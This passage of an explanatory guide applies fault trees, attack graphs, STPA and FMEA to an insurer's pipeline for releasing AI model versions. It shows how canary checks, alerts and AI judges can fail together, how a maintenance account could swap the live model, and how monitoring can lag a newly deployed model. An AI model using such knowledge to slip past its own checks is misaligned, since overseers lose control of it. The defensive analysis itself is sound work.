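      +-- The alert does not reach the engineer         0.02
      +-- The rollback does not work                    0.05
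```

The numbers are invented. The 0.01 is the chance that the pipeline is misconfigured in a given release. The 0.05 is the chance that the canary check misses a bad version when there is one, and the last two numbers are also chances of failing when needed. The output filter does not appear because it cannot end the loss as the team defined it. It may block some bad answers, but the wrong version is still in service.

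### The four cut sets

A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the loss. It is minimal if leaving out any one of them would prevent the loss. To find the minimal cut sets, the team takes one failure from each branch of the tree:

(registry OR pipeline) AND canary AND (alert OR rollback)

There are two ways in, one check to get past and two ways for the reversal to fail, which makes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 minimal cut sets of three failures each. The team calculates the chance of each set by multiplying the chances of its three failures.

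| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Expected losses per million releases |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, canary, alert | 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 1 |
| Registry, canary, rollback | 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Pipeline, canary, alert | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 10 |
| Pipeline, canary, rollback | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 25 |

The sum is 38.5 per million. It is slightly too high because it counts a release more than once when, for example, both the alert and the rollback fail. The exact figure is

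(1 − 0.999 × 0.99) × 0.05 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.0000379

or about 0.000038, one release in 26,000. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider simple addition accurate enough as long as the individual chances are below about 0.1.

Even without the numbers, the list shows whether the tree has a single point of failure, which is a cut set with only one failure in it. This tree has none. The team can also use the tree to find which failures it would have to rule out to make the loss impossible. The handbook calls such a group a minimal path set, though it suggests "prevention set" as a clearer name. The insurer has three such sets, so it could prevent the loss with a canary check that never misses, a registry and pipeline that never let a bad version in, or an alert and rollback that always work.

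### When one event causes several failures

The team could multiply the chances only by assuming that the failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. The general rule for two failures is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

If the failures are independent, the last term is P(B). If B always follows A, the term is 1, and requiring a second failure adds no protection.

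The maintenance account from the previous section violates the assumption, because anyone who misuses it can cause all three failures in the first row of the table at once. The team had estimated the chance of that combination at one in a million. Misuse of the account is a minimal cut set by itself. If the chance of misuse is 0.0005 per release, the total chance of a loss per release rises from 0.000038 to 0.00054, about fourteenfold. With one release a week, the average time between losses falls from about 500 years to about 36.

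The arithmetic for the first tree was correct, but the tree was missing an event. The missing event must have the same name everywhere it appears in the tree, because fault-tree software identifies events by name. If the team entered the misuse under three names, the software would treat it as three independent events and calculate 0.0005 cubed, or about one loss in eight billion releases.

The account is an example of common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate protections. In their handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system that fails only if three identical components all fail, in which each component has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If one per cent of failures come from a shared cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw,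 the chance becomes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. They list shared design flaws, installation errors, maintenance errors and harsh environments as typical causes, and recommend allowing for a common cause wherever identical active components back each other up.

The insurer has a less obvious link between its canary check and its monitoring software, because both watch for errors. A model that answers fluently but wrongly may produce no errors, so a bad model that gets past the canary check will probably get past the alert too, unless its answers also change an unusual number of claims. If the alert fails in half of the cases that the canary check has missed, instead of one in fifty, the total without the account rises from 0.000038 to about 0.00029, even though the cut sets are the same. A second measurement that does not depend on errors, such as having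 claims handlers read a sample of answers, would help more than a more reliable alert on the same measurement.

Using different software for each protection helps less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version of a program from the same requirements. Each version went through a million automated tests, and many failed on the same inputs, according to a summary by Ganssle, an engineer who edits a newsletter on embedded systems. The results ruled out independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but the experiment covered only one programming problem.

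Recent studies of language models point the same way. Companies often use such models as judges of other models' answers, and a canary check or an output filter could work like this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A common formula for the number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is

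n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For these ten judges it gives about 3.5, the same figure that Hossain and colleagues report. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about five per cent of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

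These studies measured models on test questions, so they can't provide a number for a particular release check. But they are good evidence against multiplying the miss rates of two AI-based checks as if they were independent. Buying the second model from another company may reduce the overlap in what the two checks miss without eliminating it.

### Two ways to measure importance

Several measures can help the team decide which failure to work on, but two of the most common often rank failures differently.

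Birnbaum importance is the change in the total risk per unit change in one failure's chance. The name comes from the mathematician Zygmunt Wilhelm Birnbaum, and Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, writes the measure as a derivative. With independent failures, there is an easier way to calculate it:

Birnbaum importance = total risk if the failure is certain − total risk if it is impossible

If the pipeline is certain to be misconfigured, the chance of a loss is 0.05 × 0.069 = 0.00345, where 0.069 is the chance that the reversal fails. If misconfiguration is impossible, only the registry can let in a bad version, and the chance of a loss is 0.00000345. The difference is about 0.0034. The same calculation for the canary check gives a difference of 0.00076.

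Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given failure. The team adds up the values of those cut sets and divides by the sum for all the cut sets. The canary check is in all four, so its importance is 38.5 ÷ 38.5 = 1.00. The pipeline is in two, which gives 35 ÷ 38.5 = 0.91.

| Failure | Chance | Birnbaum, without the account | Fussell-Vesely, without the account | Fussell-Vesely, with the account |
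|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry overwritten | 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pipeline misconfigured | 0.01 | 0.0034 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Canary check misses | 0.05 | 0.00076 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Alert fails | 0.02 | 0.00052 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Rollback fails | 0.05 | 0.00054 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Account misused | 0.0005 | – | – | 0.93 |

The shares in a column add up to more than 1 because most cut sets contain three failures.

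Birnbaum importance measures how much worse off we are if a given failure happens. It depends on the protections behind that failure and ignores how likely the failure is. A bad version from the registry goes through the same checks as one from the pipeline, so the registry and the pipeline score almost the same, although the pipeline fails ten times as often. Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025), a set of lecture notes, states more generally that when components are independent, the measure does not depend on the component's own reliability. Fussell-Vesely importance measures how much each failure contributes to the present risk.

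The difference affects how the insurer should spend its time. If a week's work could lower either chance by 0.005, working on the pipeline would prevent about 17 losses per million releases and working on the canary check about 4. If it could halve either chance, working on the canary check would be slightly better, preventing 19 losses compared with 17 for the pipeline. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, by Laitonen and Niemelä of the Finnish nuclear regulator, also ties the choice of measure to the decision at hand.

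The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the head of the NRC, warns that these measures have several limitations. One is that an incomplete model distorts them. In the insurer's table, adding the account to the tree lowers the canary check's share from 1.00 to 0.07, and even a perfect canary check would leave the total at 0.0005.

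The committee also warns that a group of items can matter even when no single item in it does. In the insurer's tree, the alert and the rollback have shares of 0.29 and 0.71 of the risk that remains when the account is left out. Together they account for all of that risk, as the canary check does by itself. The canary check ranks first partly because the team drew it as one event. If the team had split it into "limit too loose" and "too little traffic to tell", each half would have scored lower, even though the system was the same. It is therefore safer to compare whole stages of protection as well as single failures, particularly when different people drew different parts of the tree.

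### Attack graphs and minimum cuts

Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures makes more sense for accidents than for attacks. Three separate accidents in one release are unlikely, but an attacker who can reach three protections will disable all three on purpose. For attacks, the number of permissions required and which permissions lead to others matter more.

In an attack graph, each point is an account or a system, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use or change the second. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies such graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used system for managing accounts and permissions in a company network.

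The insurer's team can draw a small attack graph by hand. As in an assumed-breach assessment, the team supposes that an intruder already has the login of an engineer or outside contractor, and asks whether the intruder could use it to change the model on the live servers.

```
Engineer's login ---> Pipeline settings --------------------------------+
       |                                                                |
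       v                                                                v
Staging system -----> Maintenance account ---> Model registry ---> Live servers
       ^
       |
Contractor's login
```

Engineers and contractors can both edit scripts in staging. Those scripts use the maintenance account, which can write to the registry that supplies models to the live servers. Engineers can also edit the pipeline settings, which determine what the servers load. There are therefore three routes to the live servers, two from the engineer's login and one from the contractor's.

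A choke point is a point or permission that many routes share. The maintenance account is one, since two of the three routes pass through it. A minimum cut is the smallest set of permissions whose removal leaves no route. The engineer's two routes have no arrow in common, so removing one permission cannot block both. The team can block all three routes by removing two permissions: the maintenance account's permission to write to the registry and the engineer's permission to edit the pipeline settings on their own.

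More routes start from the engineer's login than from the contractor's, so a team that simply ranked the logins might remove both of the engineer's permissions and leave the contractor's route open. Ngo similarly criticizes methods that score each weakness separately, because they overlook how weaknesses combine along a route.

A minimal cut set in a fault tree is easy to confuse with a minimum cut in an attack graph. The first is a group of failures that together cause the loss, while the second is a group of elements whose removal prevents the attack. The fault tree's closest equivalent to a minimum cut is a prevention set.

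Some arrows have to stay, such as the one from the registry to the servers, because the insurer releases models that way. But the insurer can require a second person to approve changes to the pipeline settings, so that one stolen login is no longer enough to change them. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) also counts monitoring as a way to block a route, and notes that blocking can take work because someone may first have to check what the change would break. Ngo proposes software that shows an administrator one route at a time and asks which permission on it to remove, until no route is left or the administrator has answered an agreed number of questions. A review team could do much the same with the engineers at a whiteboard.

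Graphs of real company networks are far larger, often with hundreds of thousands of points and millions of arrows, according to Ngo. Ngo also writes that most existing methods analyse a single snapshot, which goes out of date as people log in and administrators grant new permissions. A map of one release system is much smaller, but it also goes out of date.

The graph contains no probabilities and doesn't show whether a check would catch the intruder along the way, so it helps to take the result back to the fault tree. Suppose the insurer removes only the maintenance account's permission to write to the registry. The account can still loosen the canary limit and silence the alerts, but a bad version now has to come from somewhere else. The account is no longer a cut set by itself, and the total falls from 0.00054 to about 0.000043, close to its value before the team found the account. The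 account was meant only for staging, so it probably doesn't need to write to the live registry.

There are reasons to expect such choke points in AI deployments. Russel Van Tuyl, whose team at the security company SpecterOps tests companies' AI systems, writes in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) that these systems "tend to concentrate access". He explains that companies make a chatbot useful by connecting it to email, documents, customer records and cloud services, and that each connection tends to bring more service accounts and access tokens. He finds mostly familiar mistakes, such as overly broad permissions, and advises companies to list their non-human identities and follow the routes across platforms.

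This is a practitioner's testimony, and he gives no counts or comparison with other software. His company also has a commercial interest, since SpecterOps' *Secure your AI Enterprise* advertises a product that maps such routes. His account is a good reason for a team to look for concentrated access, but it doesn't show how often the team will find any.

### The objection that the chances are guesses

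Nobody has years of failure records for the insurer's canary check or for most new AI systems, so a critic could fairly call the total of 0.00054 a guess stated more precisely than the evidence supports.

Multiplying the estimates makes the problem worse. If each of the five chances in the first tree could be half or double the team's figure, the total could range from about 0.000005 to 0.0003, a more than sixtyfold difference. The insurer should therefore not tell its managers that it expects one loss in 26,000 releases, and it would be unwise to approve a launch because the total fell just below a limit.

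The cut sets do not change, because they depend only on the gates, and a team could find them without estimating any probabilities. However wrong the estimates are, the loss in the first tree takes three failures, and misuse of the maintenance account is enough by itself.

Rankings are less reliable than cut sets but usually more reliable than totals. If the team had overestimated the chance of misuse tenfold, the account would still contribute more than half of the risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses less than 20 per cent of the basic events contributed more than 90 per cent of the total, and that the importance of different groups of events often differed by factors of ten or more. With gaps that large, precise data make little difference to the order. A gap such as 1.00 against 0.91 is too small to determine the order.

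Their handbook also describes a calculation from early in the Apollo programme that gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back. The result discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis, and it relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. By abandoning the calculation because of its total, NASA also lost a way to compare how much each failure contributed to the risk.

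The insurer can use rehearsals to improve its guesses for the larger probabilities in the tree. If the canary check caught the bad model in each of 60 independent rehearsals, the team could be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that a failure probability is below 0.0005 would take about 6,000 rehearsals. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, or show that separately written versions fail independently at those rates. Rehearsals cannot measure the chance of misuse, because it depends on whether somebody wants to attack the insurer.

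Where no drill is possible, giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Jackson et al., 2025) describes a framework in which assessors place risks in bands and record their assumptions and uncertainty. The insurer could write "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000" for the account and calculate the total at both ends of that range.

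Jackson and colleagues also raise a more serious objection to the tree itself. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. That works reasonably well for reactors and spacecraft, but a language model can fail in ways nobody listed, and its output may hide the error. Their paper is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control of advanced AI, where the range of possible failures is much wider than in a release pipeline. Most of the insurer's tree describes ordinary software and permissions. The open-ended failures fall under one event, "the canary check misses it", and the team would do better not to break that event down, because it can't list every kind of bad answer.

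Cut sets therefore remain correct when the probability estimates are wrong, but not when the tree omits an event. One omission made the insurer's first total wrong by a factor of fourteen, a larger error than if every true probability had been twice the team's estimate. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a fault tree includes only the faults its analysts consider realistic. Analysts usually leave out improvised mistakes, such as an engineer rolling back the wrong server under pressure, because there are too many to list. Because a fault tree is built from failures, it also can't represent a loss in which every component works as its designers intended.

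## Finding unsafe decisions in a working system

Google Maps receives lists of road closures from outside suppliers. In one design for publishing them, a program compared each new list with the previous one and sent only the differences to the map. Suppose a new list adds a closure on 25th Street, but the command to add it never takes effect. When the next list arrives, the closure is on both lists, so the program finds no difference and doesn't resend the command, and the map keeps showing the closed road as open.

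In *STPA for Software Systems*, a training session by Google staff, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) stress that every component in this case worked as designed. A fault tree could include the lost command, and engineers could make such losses rarer, but the flaw would remain because the program had no information about what was actually on the map. Google's engineers used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find the flaw before it caused an incident. STPA is a pencil-and-paper method for finding harmful commands and misleading feedback, even where no component has broken.

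Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA in the early 2000s, and safety engineers have used it in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine. A team using it defines losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what, lists the commands that would be unsafe, and works out how each could happen.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The insurer's list of losses can stay as it is. A hazard leads to a loss only when conditions are bad enough, so it can last a long time before it does any harm. A faulty model version might run for a day before a customer asks the kind of question it gets wrong, which gives the insurer time to remove it.

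The team then turns each hazard into constraints. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, slides from a workshop at MIT, write two for each hazard. One rules out the state, and the other says what must happen if it occurs anyway. For the hazard "a server answers customers with a version that has not passed its checks", the insurer might write:

- servers must answer customers only with versions that have passed the checks
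- if a server runs any other version, the engineer on duty must know within five minutes

### Drawing the control structure

STPA describes a system as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller makes decisions using its process model, which is the information it holds about the state of the process. A person's process model is what they believe is going on.

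Two loops matter most in the insurer's releases. The canary check decides whether to promote a new version from the first server to the second, and the engineer on duty decides whether to roll back.

```
  Canary check                        Engineer on duty
    |        ^                          |          ^
 promote     |                       roll back   alerts
 or stop     |                          |          |
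    v        |                          v          |
 Release   error                     Rollback   Monitoring
 pipeline  rate                        job      software
    |        |                          |          ^
    v        |                          v          |
 +----------------------------------------------------+
 |                  The two servers                   |
 +----------------------------------------------------+
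```

Most of these parts were already on the team's data-flow diagram, but data-flow diagrams don't distinguish commands from feedback. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus shows one with 33 boxes and asks where a reader would start looking for flaws. He writes that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. In one real case with only four boxes, his team noticed immediately that one controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions. He has found that most developers design commands carefully but spend little or no time on feedback.

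*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google (USENIX, December 2024), lists four things every controller needs, taken from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe it. If someone uses the maintenance account to silence the alerts, the insurer's engineer loses the way to observe the process.

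An AI model can appear twice in the diagram because it can be both a controller and a controlled process (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The pipeline controls which model the insurer's servers run, and that model sends commands to the claims-database tool. A fuller analysis would therefore treat "close this claim" as a command too.

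The team should also ask who sets the rules each controller follows. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to examine what AI developers publish about their safety arrangements. The study found descriptions of enforcement, such as access control and restricted environments for running code, but nothing about who writes the policies being enforced. The developers may well have people who write these policies without saying so. At the insurer, asking who can change the canary limit would lead the team to the maintenance account.

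### Four ways a command can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard because someone gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Whether a command is unsafe depends on the circumstances. Klein and colleagues give the example of "use butter knife", which nobody can call safe or unsafe without knowing what the knife is for. Each entry in the team's table therefore has to name both the command and the circumstances.

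| | Promote this version | Roll back |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The canary check holds back a version that repairs a leak of personal details | The engineer leaves a version in service that is closing claims wrongly |
| Given | The canary check promotes a version that gives customers wrong answers | The engineer restores a version with a known security flaw |
| Mistimed or out of order | The canary check promotes a version before it has answered enough questions to judge | The engineer restores the old model before the settings it depends on |
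| Wrong duration | The pipeline stops partway, and the servers run different versions for days | The engineer ends the rollback after one server, and the other keeps the faulty version |

A rollback can work perfectly and still do harm, but the fault tree included only the case where rollback doesn't work. Thomas and colleagues list two harmful cases, one where the earlier version has a security problem and one where it is incompatible with the database's current structure. If the insurer's rule were "when in doubt, roll back", the engineer could cause either one by following it.

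The last row applies mainly to commands that take time to carry out. Thomas and colleagues describe releases and rollbacks that reach 1 per cent of the service, then 10 per cent, then all of it. If an engineer stops a rollback early because the alerts have stopped, some customers keep getting the faulty version.

### How a sound check can promote a bad version

Once the team has its list, it asks why each unsafe command might occur. The two Google courses divide the possible reasons into four groups according to where in the loop the problem lies. For an engineer who fails to remove a harmful version, they suggest examples such as these:

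- **The decision:** The alerts are correct, but two teams share the duty and each expects the other to respond.
- **The feedback:** The monitoring software sends artificial test requests, and the fault affects only parts of the service that those requests never reach.
- **The path of the command:** The engineer orders a rollback, but a freeze on changes blocks it.
- **The controlled process:** The order arrives, but the old version can't restart because someone has switched off another service it needs.

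The courses sometimes disagree on the grouping. One puts an engineer's missing permission under the path of the command, and the other puts it under the controlled process. The disagreement matters little as long as the team finds the missing permission.

One unsafe command in the insurer's system is "the canary check promotes a version that gives customers wrong answers". Suppose the check has the right limit, 2 per cent errors, and compares the numbers correctly. The team then has to ask how a bad version could show an error rate within that limit.

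If a new model is not ready within ten minutes, the server keeps answering with the old one so that customers don't have to wait. In a hypothetical release, version 8 is replacing version 7 and the network is slow.

| Time | What happens | First server runs | Second server runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The pipeline starts copying version 8 to the first server | 7 | 7 |
| 10:10 | Version 8 is not ready, so the server stays on version 7 | 7 | 7 |
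| 10:15 | The canary check starts measuring the first server's errors | 7 | 7 |
| 10:45 | The check finds 0.5 per cent errors and promotes version 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 10:50 | The first server finishes loading version 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 11:05 | The second server finishes loading version 8 | 8 | 8 |

Version 8 had a 6 per cent error rate, high enough for the canary check to stop it, but every answer in the check's sample came from version 7. The server kept the service running, the measured error rate was accurate for that sample, the check applied its limit, and the pipeline acted on the result. By 11:05 all the insurer's customers were using version 8, which no canary check had tested.

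Alerts should follow within minutes. But the engineer can see that version 8 passed its check at 10:45, and may look for the cause elsewhere. Klein and colleagues give a similar example, in which the engineer blames a change in traffic for errors caused by a new release. A pass from the wrong version can therefore make both the check and the rollback less effective.

Rehearsals might never reveal this. If the staging copy has a fast network, version 8 always loads in time there, and the canary check could catch a bad model in 60 rehearsals out of 60.

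The team can turn the scenario into a design requirement: *the canary check must not promote a version unless its measurements come from that version.* To meet it, engineers would need to make three changes:

- Each server calculates a fingerprint (a short code that changes if the file changes) from the weights it has loaded, and adds it to the log entry for every answer.
- The canary check counts only answers whose fingerprint matches the approved version, and needs at least 1,000 of them.
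- If it has too few after an hour, it stops the release and tells the release manager.

The server has to compute the fingerprint from the loaded weights. If it copied the version number from the release order, the log would show the version that was supposed to be loaded, and the check would have passed version 8 as before. The last change matters because a check that counts missing evidence as a pass would promote a version nobody had used. To test the requirement, the team can hold the first server on an old version and confirm that the check blocks promotion of the new one.

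The requirement doesn't help with fluent but wrong answers, which an error rate misses.

### Safeguards that match the deployed model

Knowing which model is running also makes it possible to check whether its safeguards suit it. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues list is a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Their first constraint requires safeguards to match or exceed those capabilities at all times. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

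A study of AI coding agents used inside the companies that develop them singles out the day a company replaces the model, because the agents' behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring is still adjusted to the old model. The study is based on a generic company reconstructed from public documents and, by its own account, has not confirmed that these problems occur in practice. The reasoning applies to any deployment that changes its model more often than its safeguards.

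Suppose version 7 of the claims assistant changes at most one claim per conversation. Version 8 is better at long tasks and will change five if a customer complains about five. The insurer tested its filter and set its alerts with version 7, so nobody knows whether they would catch a mistake repeated across several claims. Finding out requires testing version 8 with the database tool attached.

The insurer could require each approval to name the filter, alert ranges and tool permissions that staff tested with that version, and have the pipeline refuse any other combination. If a mismatch still reaches customers, the tool could lose its permission to change claims until staff have tested the combination, while the assistant continues to answer questions. A rollback would also need to restore a tested combination, since an old model may not work properly with new safeguards.

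### Google's quota incident

Google first used STPA in 2020. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that its reliability engineers had long used error budgets, which allow a service a certain amount of failure. That approach does not suit losses such as privacy breaches, where the acceptable number is zero. Studying past incidents also doesn't help much with failures that have never happened.

Their main example is an outage in 2021. Google sets quotas on the computing resources that some of its internal software may use. A program called a rightsizer watches actual use and lowers the quota of any service that consistently needs less. The incident unfolded in this order:

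1. The rightsizer received incorrect information about how much a critical service was using.
2. It calculated a new quota far below what the service needed.
3. As a precaution, the system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene.
4. Nobody received a message about the pending reduction.
5. The system applied the reduction, and a significant outage followed.

The hazard existed for weeks before the loss. Lowering a quota below a service's real needs was an unsafe control action, but the delay before it took effect left plenty of time to cancel it. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident, with a delay of 30 days, and adds that no engineer was watching the signs of the coming change. A delay like this one, or like the insurer's pause between its first and second servers, protects a system only if somebody learns what is about to happen.

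Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that engineers had given a lot of attention to the calculation of new quotas but understood much less about the measurements it relied on, which came from several data collectors through complicated steps. An analysis of the rightsizer quickly raised the possibility that these measurements were too low. It is unclear from the article whether this analysis came before or after the outage, so the case is useful for explaining the method but is weaker evidence that it works.

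Google's reported results are encouraging but hard to check. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios in all, with a wide range of impacts. Thomas and colleagues report that 26 engineer-hours of analysis found seven critical flaws in an approved design that was ready to ship. They say that fixing the flaws prevented an outage for every user in a region. Klein and colleagues are probably describing the same analysis, since they also give 26 hours for the road-closure system, compared with months if the flaws had come to light in use.

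These accounts come from people who teach or promote the method, and the months saved are a rough estimate of something that did not happen. Nobody reports what another method would have found in the same 26 hours. Thomas and colleagues say, without giving details, that STPA has several times identified flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. That might be better evidence, but it would also mean that Google knew about those flaws and did not fix them in time.

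### Comparisons with failure mode analysis

The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts go through the components one at a time and ask how each could fail and what would follow. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA, and a second, who had not looked at those results, used FMEA.

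| Found by | Hazards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | The brake pressure is wrong because a signal about the car's status is missing |
| STPA only | 11 | The car brakes without need because of a false signal |
| FMEA only | 8 | The switch to manual braking fails |

The study's text gives 13 shared hazards because it counts FMEA's entries, and FMEA sometimes had two entries for one STPA hazard. STPA missed the failed switch to manual braking, which was among the risks FMEA rated highest, so its omissions were not all minor. It also missed an attacker posing as a measuring device. FMEA missed all three cases of unwanted braking.

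The paper concludes that STPA and FMEA deliver similar results. They also took about the same time, by its rough estimate. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing communication, and found interaction hazards that FMEA missed. FMEA did about as well on software errors, which is surprising because STPA's supporters often claim an advantage there. Neither method found any human errors, possibly because the system needs little from the driver. Because each method had only one analyst, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

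Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, found a larger difference. They divided 21 students into three groups, which used STPA, FMEA and fault trees to find safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system.

| Method | Mean share of requirements found | Mean share of requirement types found | Mean time in minutes |
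|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 |

STPA found about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA in 23 per cent more time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, but they calculated it from the requirements that all the methods combined reported, so a requirement that every group missed did not count. The three shares add up to 1, which suggests that they counted a requirement twice if two methods found it. They did not report how many of the requirements were correct, and a group that wrote a longer list would have scored better.

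The comparison also used only nine reports, three for each method. The groups using STPA almost ran out of time in their two-hour sessions and might have found more with longer. Both studies used vehicles with sensors and brakes, where control loops are easy to see, so neither shows how STPA would perform on a release pipeline.

Still, the studies give little reason to replace a component-by-component check with STPA. Sulaman and colleagues found 30 different hazards, 22 of them with STPA and 19 with FMEA. The insurer could use STPA for its few important decisions and a simpler check for the remaining components.

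### Time, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA can generate a lot of work. The insurer's two commands, with four kinds of unsafe action and four groups of causes, give at least 32 questions. But the team doesn't have to pursue every question in full detail. Sulaman and colleagues cite Fleming and others, who point out that analysts can stop once they find an effective remedy. Once the team has decided to require matching fingerprints, for example, it doesn't need to list every reason a server might load a model slowly.

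The time needed to learn the method may be the greater obstacle. Holthaus writes that people learning STPA need guidance from someone experienced, and that a two-day course was too short to teach them how much detail to put in a control structure. About half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop attended, and most attendees never tried the method on their own systems. The 26 hours that Google reports may therefore be a poor estimate of how long a first attempt would take at an insurer. Reviewers with no experienced colleague could start with a single decision, such as promotion.

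The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources. They present their results as one defensible application of the method and argue that it makes such judgements easy to inspect, which helps only if somebody inspects them. The insurer could have the engineer on duty and the release manager draw the loops separately, since they may disagree about what the canary check measures. It could also use a language model to suggest further scenarios, as Carlucci and colleagues did, but they warn that the model can influence which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee a complete list.

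STPA produces no probabilities and has no step for ranking its findings. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they lacked operating data. A team with a fault tree can add a scenario to the tree and see roughly how much that scenario matters. Suppose, as a guess, that in one release out of 50 the first server is still running the old version throughout the canary check. The chance that the check misses a bad version then rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. Leaving out the maintenance account, the chance of a loss per release rises from about 0.000038 to 0.000052.

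That is an increase of more than a third, but it is much smaller than the 0.0005 that the account adds. The increase could be larger if a false pass makes the engineer slower to roll back, which the calculation ignores. Instead of this arithmetic, Google's courses use a chart of effort against impact to find the proposed fixes that have a high impact for little effort. A team can do this in an afternoon, but it still has to judge the impact of each fix.

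## Ranking the control points and setting limits for them

The insurer's team now has a long list of threats, cut sets, attack routes and unsafe commands, and it can't fix or watch all of them. Importance measures can rank the failures whose probabilities the team has estimated, but it has estimated only a handful. Many industries use scores to rank failures that lack such estimates.

### Multiplying three scores

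Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the component-by-component check, usually ends with a ranking of the failures. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A high detection score means people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. Analysts multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then address the failures with the highest numbers first.

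Suppose the insurer's team scores these two failures:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer sees another person's medical records | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The assistant gives an out-of-date phone number | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

The ranking treats them as equally urgent, which few customers would accept.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the scores are only ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. Only 120 different products are possible, and 24 combinations of scores give 60. A one-point change can also affect the product unevenly. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first product and 24 to the second.

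The usual fix is to look at severity first. Quality Digest (2020) reports that the car industry's older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings. A joint handbook from the American industry group AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA QMC, replaces the product with an "action priority" (AIAG, *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*; VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). Analysts look this up in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021) has added the method to its FMEA standard.

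Hospitals have used a similar rule. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of how staff handle experimental drugs, kept every failure with the top severity score. The product of the scores is still used too. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* selected failures with a product of 100 or more, partly to keep the number of failures manageable.

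### When two teams score the same process

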